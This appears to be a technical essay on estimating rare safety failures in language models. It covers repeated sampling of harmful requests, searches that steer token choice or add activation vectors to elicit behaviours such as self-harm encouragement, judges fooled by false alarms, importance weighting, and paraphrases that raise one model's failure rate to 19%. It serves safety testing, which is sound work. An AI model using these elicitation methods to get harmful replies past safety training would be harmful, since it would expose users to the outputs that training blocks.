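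A failure can also be rare among the replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table compares these samples with one reply in which the model always chose its most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | After 10,000 samples |
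|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most replies to such requests are similar refusals, so the method in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) drops repetitive replies early. It starts 1,024 replies, pauses each after 64 tokens, and keeps 256 that are probable under the model and differ in meaning. It then extends those, keeps 64, and continues this way until 16 full replies remain.

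Across four open models and four sets of harmful requests, this method produced at least one unsafe reply to 83% of requests, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary replies. With 64 final replies, the figures were 96% and 70%. These comparisons favour the method because they leave out the computing time spent on unfinished replies. With its settings, the 16-reply version generates about 94,000 tokens per request, enough for 184 ordinary replies of 512 tokens. The 64-reply version nearly matched the results of 1,024 full replies, which is a fairer comparison. Hajra and colleagues put the method's computation at 8% to 29% of that for full sampling. The method also reads the model's internal vectors, which a black-box tester can't do.

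Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, instead change how the model picks its tokens. They start from BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios for a described behaviour, plays the user, and rates each conversation from 0 to 10. Their extension, WILT, lets this auditor revise its approach after seeing earlier ratings. It also runs the model under test twice for each token, once normally and once with an instruction to show the behaviour, and combines the two sets of probabilities:

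log p(token | conversation) + β log p(token | conversation and instruction).

Suppose one token has a probability of 50% normally and 1% under the instruction, while another has 2% and 60%. With β = 1, the products are 0.005 and 0.012, so the second token becomes the more likely choice. The method needs next-token probabilities, but not the model's weights.

In tests of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the average rating rose from 51% of the maximum, for the best of eight ordinary attempts, to 100%. Revising only the auditor's messages raised it to 66%, and changing only the token choice raised it to 99.5%. WILT got higher ratings than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 pairings of four small models with eight behaviours.

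Ordinary sampling could eventually produce ratings as high as those obtained with the instruction, so the instruction did not necessarily put the behaviour into the model. In six tests with single replies, matching one steered sample took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples, with a median of 48.5.

### When the search fools the judge

A graded score can also lead a search to failures that aren't real. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million, and its judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A million random replies then contain about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. A search that follows the judge's score will probably find a false alarm first and then look for more texts like it.

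Picking the best-scoring candidate makes this worse, because the top score is often partly due to the judge's errors. If those errors vary as much as the candidates' true scores, and both are roughly Gaussian, about half of the winner's lead over the average is error. Testing more candidates increases both the lead and the error in it.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can be wrong. But even if every flagged reply from Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, that would affect only 17.9% of requests. False alarms therefore couldn't account for the 74% on Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's replies.

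Skapars and Manino used the same judge to guide the search and to measure its success, so their ratings are vulnerable to this problem. When they had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the conversations again, WILT still led the methods that don't use its token steering by about 40 points. This is good evidence that the search did more than exploit one judge, although two language models can make the same mistakes. They also had each behaviour's judge rate conversations from the searches for other behaviours. The judge for reinforcing delusions rated many of these highly, probably because its criteria were too vague.

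A tester can avoid some of this by keeping the judge out of the search. Hajra and colleagues select unfinished replies by probability and variety, so the judge rates only the final 16 or 64. When a search does need a judge, the tester should rerun the prompts it selected, have a second judge rate the new replies, and read a sample of those replies.

### From hits to a failure rate

If nine in ten of a search's final candidates fail, that shows how well the search has concentrated on failures. To estimate how often failures happen in use, the tester has to give less weight to inputs that the search tried more often than they would occur in use.

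Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the search. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) over all failing inputs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

P_fail = Σ p(x) 1{x fails} = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1{x fails}.

The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from q. With N such inputs, the estimate is

P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ w(x_i) 1{x_i fails}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

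This is called importance weighting, or importance sampling. Suppose 1% of questions to the airline's chatbot mention a violin case, but the tester uses 800 of 1,000 queries on them. Within each group, those that mention a violin case and those that don't, the tester samples questions in proportion to how often users ask them.

| Question | Share in use | Share in the search | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
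|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin case | 1% | 80% | 0.0125 | 240 | 3.00 |
| Anything else | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 1 | 4.95 |

The search has a hit rate of 24.1%, but the estimated failure rate is 0.795%. Without the single failure on an ordinary question, the estimate would have been 0.3%.

The calculation requires both p(x) and q(x). CMA-ES provides q(x) in each generation because it samples from a known Gaussian. A genetic algorithm or a chain of rewrites usually doesn't, because nobody can add up all the ways it might have produced a given text. Skapars and Manino could in principle compute weights for their steered replies, but their method never picks tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so the estimate would miss failures that contain those tokens. Their ratings can't replace a failure rate either. On Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the ratings for political bias and self-harm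 encouragement by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but ordinary sampling needed 63 samples to match steering on political bias and 898 on self-harm encouragement.

Even a good estimate of the failure rate depends on the chosen input distribution, p(x). When Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, 30.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings produced a reply of 20,000 tokens, compared with 1.8% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings.

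### When the weights mislead

The weight of a text is a product with one factor per token, so small differences build up. Suppose half of the possible tokens at each position make up group A by probability, and the search raises the group's share to 60%. Each token then contributes a factor of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 if it belongs to group A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 if it doesn't. The average squared factor is

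0.6 × 0.83² + 0.4 × 1.25² ≈ 1.042.

If the position has no effect on the failure, this change makes the estimate noisier, and the tester needs about 4% more samples to compensate. Over many such positions the penalty multiplies:

| Irrelevant positions | Factor by which the samples must increase |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 200 | 3,500 |
| 500 | 730 million |

CMA-ES can also narrow its search distribution so much that the importance weights have infinite variance. If p(x) is Gaussian, this happens when the search distribution is less than 71% as wide as p(x) in any direction. Most samples then get small weights, and a rare sample with a very large weight can dominate the estimate.

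The search may also miss some failures entirely. Importance weighting is correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur in use. A Gaussian always meets this condition, but a narrow one may give a distant failure so little probability that the search never samples it.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested the cross-entropy method on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The method learned to push the pendulum in one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average. Its ten runs gave similar answers, so a tester would not have detected the error by comparing them.

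The proposed method chooses a disturbance at each time step according to the current state, pushing the pendulum in the direction it leans. A small neural network learns the centre and spread of a Gaussian for each state. The method covered both kinds of fall, with an average error of 4%. On a simulated F-16 with six disturbances at each of 200 steps, its typical error was 9%, compared with 113% for the cross-entropy method.

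Once CMA-ES has found failures, a tester could stop the updates, widen the final Gaussian and draw new samples from a mixture of 90% Gaussian and 10% p(x). This mixture limits every importance weight to at most 10. Failures far from the Gaussian can still be sampled, but only a tenth as often as with ordinary random sampling from p(x), so the estimate can stay too low for a long time.

When there are few inputs, a statistical model of the results can replace the weighted samples. Moss and colleagues choose tests where the model is uncertain, where it predicts the border between passing and failing, or where it predicts likely failures. They then use it to predict the outcome on a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and calculate

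P̂_fail = Σ p(x) over predicted failures / Σ p(x) over the whole grid.

On three artificial problems with two input variables, this method needed far fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. It works with pass/fail results because the model assumes that nearby inputs usually have the same outcome. That assumption is reasonable for approach angles but much less so for prompts. A grid is also infeasible with more than a few input variables, and the model can miss a small failure region that lies between the tests.

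### Estimates that use the model's internals

Access to a language model's weights makes it easier to build a good search distribution. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They sample replies from this version and weight them by their probability under the original model.

Mixing the two models' token probabilities, or switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, can control the weights. Every factor in the weight equals 1 after the switch, so the rest of a long reply adds no noise. The cross-entropy method is used to choose the settings. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Estimates of much smaller probabilities are harder to trust, because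 the 10,000 direct samples used for comparison would usually contain no failures.

Rewording a request can greatly change its failure rate. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning and used no tricks to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the worst paraphrase raised the estimated failure rate from about one in a million to 19%. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely fail when a user words the same request differently.

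Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the prompts to predict the worst failure rates among the rest. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They divided the paraphrases at random, so almost every request appeared in both groups in different words. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts from the most extreme values in a sample.

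The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, tried to estimate even smaller probabilities. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises experiments from the paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The experiments tested methods for estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token, given random inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use the equivalent of about 65,000 model runs.

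Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changes the probability of token v at position i from p_i(v) to

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T),

where s_i(v) is the average effect of that token on the target's score, estimated from gradients, and T sets the strength of the change. It treats positions separately, so it can't represent a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, uses gradients to suggest token replacements, and favours inputs that give the target a high score.

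The remaining methods extrapolate from ordinary samples, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. One splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,000 samples yield more than four billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. A simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

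Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The version that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones. Combining the split vectors came next, while the simple Gaussian fit was barely better than always giving the same estimate. All the models had at most four layers, and ARC notes that the failures people worry about usually involve much more than one token.

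ARC still sees a use for extrapolation when searching is hopeless. Its example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but treating the output as random immediately gives that string a probability of one in 2^256.
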